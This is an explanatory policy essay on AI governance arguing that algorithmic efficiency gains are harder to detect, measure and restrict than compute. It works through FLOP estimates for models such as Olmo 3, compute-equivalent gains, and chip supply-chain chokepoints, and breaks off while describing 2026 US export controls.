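# Why algorithmic efficiency gains are harder to monitor and govern than compute

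## The three inputs to AI progress and what makes an input governable

AI governance covers the laws, norms, policies and institutions that steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). Much of it works through computing power, or "compute", which means the specialised chips developers use to build AI systems and the calculations those chips perform. Governments have subsidised chip factories, restricted chip exports, and attached legal duties to AI models whose development took more than a set amount of calculation. Compute suits this role because chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship and plug in. A better method for building AI systems is knowledge, and it lets a developer get a stronger system out of the same chips.

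The three inputs to AI progress are compute, algorithms and data. Ben Buchanan named them the "AI triad" in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and described how they fit together: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Machine learning engineers write a procedure that extracts patterns from examples, instead of writing rules for the task. "Algorithms" here means any part of that procedure, from the layout of the model to the way it adjusts itself after a mistake. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* listed the same three factors in 2018, before the triad had a name, and remarked that algorithms and data are hard to track while compute is "unusually quantifiable".

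### One training run

Olmo 3 is a useful example because its developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, published details that commercial laboratories mostly keep private. The larger of its two versions has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Its data for the main phase of training was 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. Its compute was a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100s, data-centre chips of a type known as GPUs. Its algorithms included the transformer, the standard model design, which calculates how parts of a text relate to each other, and many smaller choices, such as the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each adjustment. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that, for a single later stage of training, the team tested four learning rates at the same time, each on 256 chips, for 36 hours.

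It took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the model, and roughly 47 of those were spent on pretraining. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors slightly. The resulting model has broad knowledge but no particular tendency to answer questions.

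In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts problems, often in mathematics or programming where a computer can check the answer, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which measured the energy used to develop Olmo 3, reports that one set of chips generates the attempts and another updates the model on them. Generating the attempts takes most of the time and energy. The final reinforcement-learning runs lasted about five days, and the team lost at least one of those days to technical instability.

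Inference is the use of a trained model, as when someone types a question and gets a reply. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run a single copy, though serving millions of people at once still fills large data centres. Inference also affects how capable a system is. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes "reasoning systems" that write out intermediate steps before they answer, and that solve harder problems when developers give them more compute for those steps.

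All of this comes down to arithmetic, and the unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication on a computer. Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. For a model like Olmo 3 anyone can estimate it on paper. Processing one token involves each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so 2 FLOP. Learning from the token costs about three times as much as just processing it, because the computer must also work backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

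6 × 32 billion parameters × 5.5 trillion tokens ≈ 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP

The shortcut is fairly accurate. For Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, it gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developers' more detailed estimate in *Apertus* (2025) is 6.74 × 10^24. According to Bengio and colleagues, the largest training runs have now probably passed 10^26 FLOP. That is about a hundred times the Olmo figure.

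A count like this covers the run that produced the model but not the earlier trials, such as the four learning rates. Compute used for such experiments is called research compute, and there can be a lot of it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports about 2 million GPU-hours of production training (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) in a project that received 9 million in total. The 2 million figure excludes evaluation, experiments and all training after pretraining.

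Developers can also use one input to make up for a shortage of another. They can use compute to generate data when good data is scarce, or look for a better algorithm when they lack compute. For example, the Olmo team spent about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a government supercomputer generating artificial text for the later stages of training and filtering out problems too easy to teach the model anything. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took about 1 million GPU-hours, on faster chips.

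### Properties that make an input governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) identifies four features of an input that make it feasible for a government to act on it. Most later work on the subject uses this framework.

Detectability is how easily an outsider can tell that someone is acquiring, using or improving an input. Large clusters of AI chips are hard to hide. By the paper's calculation, 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the buildings that house them can cover several football fields.

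Quantifiability is how well a number can express the input, and whether different observers would arrive at the same number. Suppose an outsider knows nothing about Olmo 3's design but knows that it was trained on 512 H100s for about nine and a half days, then on 1,024 for another 35. An H100 can perform at most 990 trillion FLOP per second, and OpenAI suggested in 2018 that, without better information, one should assume chips in training reach a third of their maximum. These figures give a total of 1.15 × 10^24 FLOP, which is within a tenth of the figure calculated from parameters and tokens, so two people with quite different information end up with about the same number. The agreement is closer than one should usually expect, since OpenAI warned that this method can be off by a factor of two or occasionally more.

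Compute can mean the speed of hardware, in operations per second, or the total number of operations used to train a particular model. A regulator who knows a cluster's speed can work out which models it could train. For example, a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second, running at a third of its maximum, would need about five weeks to reach 10^26 FLOP.

Excludability is how far a government, or anyone else, can keep an actor from obtaining or using an input. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it. Chips are also rivalrous, meaning that the capacity occupied by one user's calculation is unavailable to everyone else. Data and algorithms are not rivalrous. Their owners can keep them secret, but after publication anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies.

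The fourth property, supply-chain concentration, is how few suppliers an input depends on. When the paper appeared, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Unlike the other three properties, concentration describes an industry at a given moment and could disappear without any change in the chips themselves. Sastry and colleagues treat it mainly as a support for the other three, which seems right, because chips are easier to count and deliveries are easier to stop when there are few factories.

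The paper rates each input as high, medium or low on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration of supply. Compute is rated high on all four. Algorithms are rated low on detectability and excludability, and medium on the other two. Data is rated low on detectability and concentration of supply, and medium on the other two. The paper also rates talent, the skilled people who produce and combine the other inputs, as low on quantifiability and medium on the rest.

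These ratings are expert judgements on a three-step scale, and no single rating should carry much weight, but the overall pattern still reflects how the field thinks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still argues for governing compute on the grounds that it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable.

### Observing, allocating, enforcing

"Governing" an input can mean several things, and they make different demands. Sastry and colleagues distinguish visibility, allocation and enforcement.

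A government may only want to observe who is training large models, how large those models are, and where they are being trained. Requiring cloud companies (which rent out computing power) to report their biggest customers would help, as would an international register of AI chips. A government can only observe what it can detect, and observation is much more useful if what it detects can also be measured.

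Or the government may want to allocate the input, meaning to change who has it and what they do with it. Examples include subsidised computing time for universities, export controls, and attempts to slow AI development as a whole. When the aim is to deny someone the input, excludability matters most. It matters less for a subsidy, because applicants come forward by themselves.

Enforcement means controlling access to the input to make developers follow other rules. A cloud company might have to refuse computing capacity to a developer that has not submitted safety audit results. Chips might carry a licence that lapses unless a regulator renews it. In the most drastic version, which the paper calls speculative, a very large training run could start only after several parties had each approved it with a cryptographic key. Enforcement needs all three basic properties because the regulator has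 to be able to detect the breach, show that the developer exceeded a numerical limit, and cut off the developer's access.

A regulator can achieve one of these aims without another, and this is probably the case for algorithms. A regulator might learn of a new training method from a whistleblower or a mandatory disclosure. That would give it visibility, but no obvious way to take the method back from the people who know it.

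### The argument in four premises

The worry about algorithmic progress follows from this framework. Sastry and colleagues, who developed the framework, conclude that progress in hardware and software will erode many of the mechanisms they describe over time.

1. A government can govern an input only so far as it can see the input, count it and withhold it.
2. Compute has these properties to a high degree.
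3. Algorithmic gains have them to a low degree.
4. Algorithmic gains substitute for compute.

Therefore, rules based on compute weaken over time.

The fourth premise does much of the work, and Olmo 3 shows how. Imagine a rule that applies to every model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. At 1.06 × 10^24, Olmo 3 falls just inside it. Now imagine that someone finds a method that halves the compute needed for a model of the same quality. The next developer gets there with 5.3 × 10^23 FLOP and falls outside the rule, with an equally capable model and without hiding anything. The chips are as visible and countable as before; the number has stopped meaning what it meant when the legislators chose it. (Researchers try to capture this with "effective compute", physical compute multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms.)

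Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that favours an international halt to frontier AI development, distinguishes two ways algorithmic progress weakens compute governance. Inside monitored data centres, a dangerous model may come to need less compute than the legal limit, which can be addressed by lowering the limit. Outside them, clusters too small for anyone to monitor become sufficient, and addressing this means finding and watching ever smaller collections of chips. At the end point Barnett describes, a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, and compute-based governance would probably be infeasible. An earlier paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), is a little more cautious, concluding that compute-based strategies "could become ineffective" if algorithms keep improving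 at their present pace.

The argument that efficiency gains weaken compute rules is clearest for a fixed level of capability, since the compute needed to match an existing model falls as methods improve. Sastry and colleagues point out that each year's most capable models may still need more compute than the previous year's, in which case a small number of visible companies would continue to build them. A rule could therefore become less effective for older capabilities but remain effective for the newest ones. The argument also assumes that efficiency gains continue and that they reach the developers the rule is meant to restrain.

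The premises are not equally secure. The third goes further than the ratings it is based on, which give algorithms a "medium" for quantifiability. The second may hold better for large clusters than for small ones. The following sections test each premise against the evidence, starting with what counts as an algorithmic gain.

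## What counts as an algorithmic efficiency gain

An algorithmic efficiency gain is a change in method that lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute, or more capability with the same compute. Researchers usually write it as a multiplier on the hardware:

E = A × C

C is physical training compute, the FLOP the chips perform. A is an efficiency factor, which equals 1 for the methods in use on some reference date. E is effective compute, the FLOP a developer would have needed to build an equally capable model with those older methods. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used an early version of this idea to estimate that the largest AI experiments had 7.5 million times more effective compute in 2018 than in 2012. They were unsure whether hardware or algorithms had contributed more.

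Suppose two developers use the reference methods, and one has a hundred times the other's compute. Someone then publishes a method that gives a tenfold gain, and both adopt it.

| | Physical compute (C) | Effective compute before (A = 1) | Effective compute after (A = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger developer | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| Smaller developer | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^25 |

The larger developer is still a hundred times ahead. But a model that takes 10^25 effective FLOP used to be out of the smaller developer's reach, and now it isn't. A model that takes 10^27 was out of everyone's reach, and now the larger developer can build it. (If the larger developer had invented the method and kept it secret, its lead would have grown to a thousandfold. If the smaller one had, the gap would have shrunk to tenfold.)

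Using a single factor A for algorithmic efficiency is a simplification. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes that a method may reduce compute twofold on a small model and tenfold on an enormous one, and that progress may be faster at reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities than at producing new ones. *GATE* keeps the concept anyway, partly because major AI companies use it in their planning.

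### Measuring one gain at a time

Nobody can observe A directly, so researchers mostly estimate the contribution of one method at a time. The usual measure is compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson and colleagues (2023) introduced in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Researchers train a model with compute C and the new method, then estimate C′, the compute needed to reach the same performance without the method. The gain is C′ / C, so a gain of 3 means that matching the model without the method takes three times the compute. Davidson and colleagues could often establish only a lower bound, using cases where a model with the method outperformed a bigger model without it.

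Developers do something similar in-house. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company tested changes for Beam, a language model whose parameters anyone can download. The team trained a ladder of models, from about 300 million to 6 billion parameters, with its existing recipe. For each one it recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better), and it fitted a curve through the results:

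L = aC^b + c

Here c is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the team used, and b is a negative number that sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. When a change lowers the loss, the team uses the curve to estimate how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss, then divides that by the compute it actually used.

The measured gain depends heavily on the curve's exponent, b. For example, if a change cuts the reducible loss by a tenth, the gain is 0.9^(1/−0.15), or about 2, with an illustrative b of −0.15, but about 8 with a b of −0.05. Reflection AI treats any change of less than 5% in the gain as noise, and found little signal in models with fewer than half a billion active parameters.

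### Where gains come from

Beam owes much of its efficiency to its architecture, a "mixture of experts". Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to 8 of them. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion on any one token, so pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using every parameter on every token would have taken 7.2 × 10^25. That 21-fold saving overstates the efficiency gain, since a conventional model of the same total size would probably have been better. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites estimates of the gain from mixtures of experts that range from 2-fold to 20-fold.

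A developer can also change the optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments to its parameters. For nearly a decade the default was AdamW, which sets the size of the adjustment for each parameter separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, adjusts a whole table of parameters as a unit. In the experiments reported in *Muon* (2025), the optimiser reached the same loss as AdamW with 48–52% of the FLOP. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the Chinese models GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among those trained with Muon.

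Other tests are less favourable to new optimisers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that they speed up training by 1.3 to 1.4 times on small models, but only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. It also reports a speed-up of up to two times from choosing a better learning rate for a widely copied older recipe, so some published gains may partly reflect a badly tuned baseline. Results also depend on whether optimisers are compared using equal data or equal time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares pairs of initially identical models, one trained with Muon and the other with AdamW. The Muon model had the lower test loss in all 20 comparisons when both used the same amount of data, but AdamW did better on language when both had the same training time, because Muon's own calculations took up more than half of that time.

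Some gains involve no new component. A 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had encouraged developers to build very large models and train them on comparatively little text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that a model's parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. They then built Chinchilla with the same compute budget as an existing model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and four times the data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

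The Chinchilla rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two, while many later developers deliberately go far beyond 20, using extra training compute to get a small model that needs less compute to run. Beam was trained on about a thousand tokens per active parameter. Two models with the same training FLOP can therefore differ in capability because their developers chose different ratios.

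Choosing better training data can also substitute for compute. Reflection AI found that standard web filters would have thrown out 80–88% of the mathematics, code and science text that it ended up using, and it built separate filters for those subjects. These gains may not last as developers scale up. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri and Duchi (2026) ran experiments with plenty of compute and scarce data. Their results suggest that, with enough compute, training on unfiltered data works best.

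The gain from reinforcement learning is much harder to express as a multiplier. Beam's main reinforcement learning run lasted four weeks on about 10,500 chips and generated more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Pretraining had taken slightly less time on 6,144 chips of the same type. Reflection AI reports that the model's abilities kept improving as the team added compute, but Forethought knows of no published work that gives the gain from reinforcement learning at each level of compute. One reason to expect the gain to grow with scale, at least up to a point, is that a model that never solves a problem gives the algorithm no success to reinforce.

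Finally, some methods apply at inference and can make a trained model cheaper to run or more capable. Speculative decoding makes it cheaper to run. Beam, for example, comes with a second model of 1.9 billion parameters that drafts upcoming tokens for the main model to check. The intermediate steps of a reasoning system make the model more capable. Davidson and colleagues devised compute-equivalent gain to measure improvements that developers make after the main training. Such improvements can raise a model's capability well after its pretraining FLOP have been counted.

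### Byrnes and his readers

Not everyone would call all of these efficiency gains. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) sorts progress in language models into five groups. Changes to the core learning algorithm, such as architectures and optimisers, are efficiency gains in the ordinary sense. He puts methods for handling long texts in a separate group because he does not know how to quantify them. "Optimizations" fit the calculation to particular hardware, and their gains are limited because a chip cannot be more than 100% in use. The fourth group is data, and the fifth contains reinforcement learning, image and sound handling, and tool use, which Byrnes considers important but "not really quantifiable" as efficiency.

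One reader replied that the gain from reinforcement learning can be quantified, because a small model trained with it can match a larger one trained without it, and the difference in size measures the gain. The reader also objected to treating data separately from algorithms. Algorithms produce synthetic data, and a collection of reinforcement-learning problems is useless without a training method that uses it, so there may be no sensible way to divide the credit. Byrnes answered that he had not meant to belittle these improvements. He was checking two published claims about the speed of progress and thought neither referred to improvements of this kind.

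He also worries about double counting. A company might run its chips at 60% of their maximum, buy more of them, drop to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and then get back to 60% through better engineering. If it counts the recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts all the new chips as extra compute, it has counted the same thing twice. Another reader supports him with figures showing that large training runs between 2019 and 2025 all achieved between 30% and 55% of their chips' maximum. (Reflection AI reports 21% for Beam, on newer chips.) *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the debate, examined a public contest to train a small model as quickly as possible. It found that savings in FLOP tracked the fall in training time well and that other software improvements looked minor.

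The size of the algorithmic gain depends heavily on the definition. Byrnes gives the example of nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 and costs about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He guesses that this 600-fold saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the learning algorithm, 2.5 from optimisations and 8 from better data. On those figures, the algorithmic gain is 5-fold if only the learning algorithm counts, 40-fold if better data also counts, and 100-fold if optimisations count too.

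The sensible definition for governance depends on what the rule restricts. If the rule sets a threshold in training FLOP, better data and reinforcement learning matter as much as a new architecture, because all three lower the FLOP needed for a given capability. Keeping chips busier does not lower that number, but it lets a developer perform the same FLOP with fewer chips or in less time, which matters a good deal if the rule is an export control on chips.

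### Gains that need scale

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, ask which gains would still be available to a developer who cannot get much compute. They compare a new method with the one it replaced, at a baseline amount of compute and at a larger amount. They call an innovation compute-independent if it gives a similar gain at both amounts, and compute-dependent if it gives a large gain at the larger amount but gives little at the baseline or makes the model worse there. They describe the change from one to the other as gradual, with no universal threshold.

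They first estimated gains from published results. The best earlier English-to-French translation system took 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP to train, and the basic transformer performed about as well with 3.3 × 10^18, a gain of more than 20 times. They estimated gains of 20–50 times for the transformer and 7–11 times for mixture of experts, and class both as compute-dependent. Their compute-independent examples have much smaller gains. Rotary embeddings, which represent the order of words, and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a model within a steady range, each give a gain of about 1.7 times. These estimates are rough because two published models usually differ in more than one respect.

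For their own experiments, they trained a small version of GPT-2 at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each, far short of the roughly 600,000 that full training would take. They then counted how many steps each modified model needed to match the plain model's final loss. A model that matched it in 25,000 steps would have a gain of 2. If a model never matched it, they used that model's own best loss as the target instead.

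| Method | Gain at about 50M parameters | Gain at about 110M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention performs the same calculation as before but rearranges it so that the chip spends less time moving data. Its gain should therefore be 1, and the 1.06 gives some idea of the noise. But it cut training time for the larger model from 484 minutes to 320. Multi-query attention saves memory by letting parts of the model share stored information. The benefit comes at inference, where its inventor measured a drop from 46 to 3.8 microseconds per token in one part of the model. In sparse attention, each token draws on only some of the earlier ones.

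Sanderson and colleagues read these results as support for their distinction, but the support is fairly weak. The combined gain from the three "compute-independent" methods roughly halved when the model doubled in size, though a gain that didn't depend on compute should have stayed about the same. Some of it presumably survives, since Beam still uses rotary embeddings and a close relative of layer normalisation. The two compute-dependent methods rose only to about level with the plain model. Those two figures are also odd, because at the larger size both methods ended with a lower loss than the plain model (3.418 against 3.542 for sparse attention), which by the study's own formula should mean a gain of at least 1. Both model sizes are well below the size at which Reflection AI found its tests informative, and the team did not test mixture of experts. Josephson (2025), who co-wrote the study,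 adds in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the team measured only loss, held data fixed and left out reinforcement learning.

The broader claim that the largest gains have needed scale has better support elsewhere, including in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The Chinchilla correction also fits this claim. Forethought reports that the Kaplan and Chinchilla recipes are about equally good at 10^20 FLOP but differ by a factor of ten or more at the largest scales. Byrnes suggests that the mistake in the Kaplan recipe lasted until 2022 partly because it did little harm until training runs became huge and finding it required many large runs.

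If gains depend on scale, A is a function of C. Suppose the new method in the earlier example multiplies effective compute by ten at 10^26 FLOP but only by two at 10^24. The larger developer still reaches 10^27, but the smaller one reaches only 2 × 10^24, so the gap widens from a hundredfold to five-hundredfold even though both have the same published method. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that restricting hardware would slow progress without stopping it. Their main real-world case is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train under American export controls, while Meta's comparable Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on better chips. The controls did not prevent DeepSeek-V3, but its developers relied on mixture of experts, which helps most when developers have a lot of compute.

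### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, examine how the same process affects who can build which AI systems. They measure efficiency in dollars, which counts both cheaper chips and better algorithms. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

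Rising efficiency has two effects in Pilz and colleagues' model. The access effect is that more developers can afford any given capability, as when the smaller developer in the two-developer example reaches 10^25. The performance effect is that each developer gets a better model for the same spending, so the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first, as the larger developer does at 10^27. Their model is conceptual and assumes that spending stays constant and that everyone gets each improvement at the same time. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that large developers have raised their spending faster than others and may keep their best methods to themselves, both of which widen the gap.

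Because of the performance effect, a regulator who wants early warning of a dangerous capability can concentrate on a few companies. Pilz and colleagues want those companies to test their models for such capabilities and report the results to governments. They also argue that monitoring the largest computing clusters would catch the training runs most likely to matter.

The access effect limits how long this works. Each year more people can build what only the leaders could build before, until there are too many to supervise. The regulator therefore has to act between a capability's discovery and its spread, for example by requiring screening of DNA orders before novices can get help designing a pathogen. A leader that publishes its model's parameters ends that interval immediately and irreversibly.

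The leaders' advantage could protect the public, since leaders would have better models than an attacker and more compute to run them on. A company might use its newest system to find and repair software flaws before criminals with last year's capabilities exploit them. This depends on the leader's models staying meaningfully better. Computers could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and when there is so little room to improve, further efficiency helps only those who are catching up. The leader would also have only a small advantage over a well-funded state, which can train models close to the frontier. And companies may have little commercial reason to build defences, or may lack legal permission to use them on sensitive networks.

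Some attacks are easier to carry out than to defend against. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxic agent designed with a modest protein model, for which even a much better model may not find a cure. The developers that spend the most also won't always be the first to build a model with dangerous uses. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, so a specialised model with dangerous uses could come from a developer that no compute rule covers.

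A company's lead helps least if the danger is a model that nobody can control. The company might recognise the danger and not deploy the model, but it couldn't safely use the model for defence, and the cost of building another would keep falling until someone less careful could afford it. Pilz and colleagues think governments may need to be able to restrict the development itself of such capabilities, including through moratoria on particular areas of research.

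## How far compute and data can be seen, counted and withheld

A government that wanted to restrict a dangerous line of AI development would probably start with chips, since most of the field regards compute as easy to detect, count and withhold. How easy it is depends on where the chips are. Nobody can hide a factory that makes AI chips, but a crate of finished chips is much easier to hide, and a chip in a rented data centre may be in a different country from the company using it.

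### From the lithography machine to the cloud customer

ASML's lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the patterns of AI chips onto silicon. ASML sells a few dozen of these machines a year to a handful of chipmakers and publishes its sales, so outsiders have a good idea of how many exist and who has them. ASML can turn down an order, and the Dutch government can refuse an export licence. Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI hardware by how ready they are, and classes restrictions on this equipment as already in use.

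The machines go to fabrication plants, or fabs. According to a count that Ansari cites, fewer than two dozen plants in the world made chips with features below 14 nanometres in 2023, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated the advanced end. Satellite images and electricity consumption show whether a fab is running. Under US rules, if a designer without US approval orders an advanced chip, the fab must presume that it is a restricted chip meant for data centres. In November 2026 the US government narrowed the ways a fab can rebut this presumption, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

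An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory. It gets less attention than lithography but is now a serious constraint on China. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory, that share could be around 1% by 2028.

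Finished chips are still fairly easy to count when their makers sell them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates sales from financial reports and company disclosures, and expresses them in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it supplies to Google. Together they had the computing power of about 2 million H100s. Customs records and estimates of domestic production suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

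Most of these chips go into large data centres, which outsiders can find and roughly measure. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Electricity meters already give a coarse measure of activity, and infrared imaging can pick up the heat of an undeclared site. Neither method shows what the chips are computing. A climate simulation also draws a lot of power for weeks, and Ansari found no published figure for how often power monitoring would misclassify such work as AI training. The chip seller, the electricity supplier and the local planning authority could each stop a large data centre from opening.

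The last step is the cloud customer, who rents chips. To bill the customer, the cloud company has to know which chips were rented, how many, for how long, and how they were connected. It can suspend the account at any time. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power draw and network traffic, but only on clusters whose users were not trying to disguise anything. Outsiders see almost none of this unless the cloud company reports it. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

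Renting also means that knowing where chips are does not show who uses them. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, counts chips that Chinese companies use through foreign clouds as well as those inside China. It estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, out of some 20 million worldwide. Rented and domestically made chips account for most of the Chinese total.

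### Counting the FLOP

Someone who knows the hardware and the running time can multiply them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, an older chip that performs at most 312 trillion operations per second:

312 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 604,800 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week

That is the chip's maximum output. At a third of that, an A100 performs about 6.3 × 10^19 FLOP a week. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which 16,000 A100s would reach in about ten weeks at this rate.

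The other method is the shortcut of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives:

6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

So Chinchilla is a factor of 17 below the European threshold.

The two methods need different information from different people. Only the developer knows the number of parameters and tokens, unless it publishes them. A cloud company or data centre owner knows how many chips were used and for how long, so a regulator can use that information to check the developer's figure. The check is imprecise because it depends on utilisation, the fraction of their maximum speed that the chips achieve. Developers have reported utilisation from 21% to 55%, and that range alone makes the highest estimate about two and a half times the lowest.

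Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that no standard method existed for counting compute, but thought the details were not critical because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, an error of a factor of two equals six months of growth. Their view seems right for sorting models into broad classes, but the details matter to a company just below a legal limit. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for model providers accept either method as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Nobody outside the company routinely checks the estimate. Ansari finds that the American, European and British approaches have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

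Deciding which calculations to count is harder. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argue that the known relationships between compute and performance concern pretraining, that later stages usually add only about 1% to the compute (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and that re-measuring a model after every fine-tuning is impractical. Recital 111 of the AI Act, a passage that explains how to read the law, also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data in the total.

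The claim that later training stages are small is out of date. By Reflection AI's figures, Beam's main reinforcement learning run took at least 1.7 times as much chip time as its pretraining. Bengio and colleagues also report that improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training. A regulator who counts only pretraining now misses much of what makes a model capable.

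A count of training compute should in principle include reinforcement learning, but including it makes the count less reliable. While a model generates its attempts at a problem, its chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and perform far fewer operations than their maximum, so assuming they run at a third of that maximum would give too high a total. To count from parameters and tokens instead, one must know how many attempts the model made and how long they were, including those the developer discarded. The two methods agreed to within a tenth for Olmo 3's pretraining, but there is no reason to expect such close agreement for reinforcement learning.

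Synthetic data raises a similar question. The Olmo team used several times as many GPU-hours to generate and filter data as to pretrain its larger model, though on slower chips. Under recital 111, the compute used to generate data counts towards a model's training total, and could easily multiply it. But one synthetic dataset can be used to train ten models, and it isn't obvious whether each model's total should include all of that compute, a tenth of it, or none if another organisation made the data and gave it away.

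When a developer fine-tunes an existing model, enlarges it, or trains a new one on its outputs (distillation), the last training run accounts for only part of the compute behind the result. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a modification far below it can still matter. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 20.

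The amount of arithmetic a given cluster can do, or that went into one pretraining run, is therefore easy to count. Most thresholds, however, refer to "the compute used to create this model", which is much vaguer.

### American export controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it both loosened and tightened the rules in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to send Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and began deciding case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The exporter must certify that total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to American customers, and that the sales will not delay American orders.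 An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

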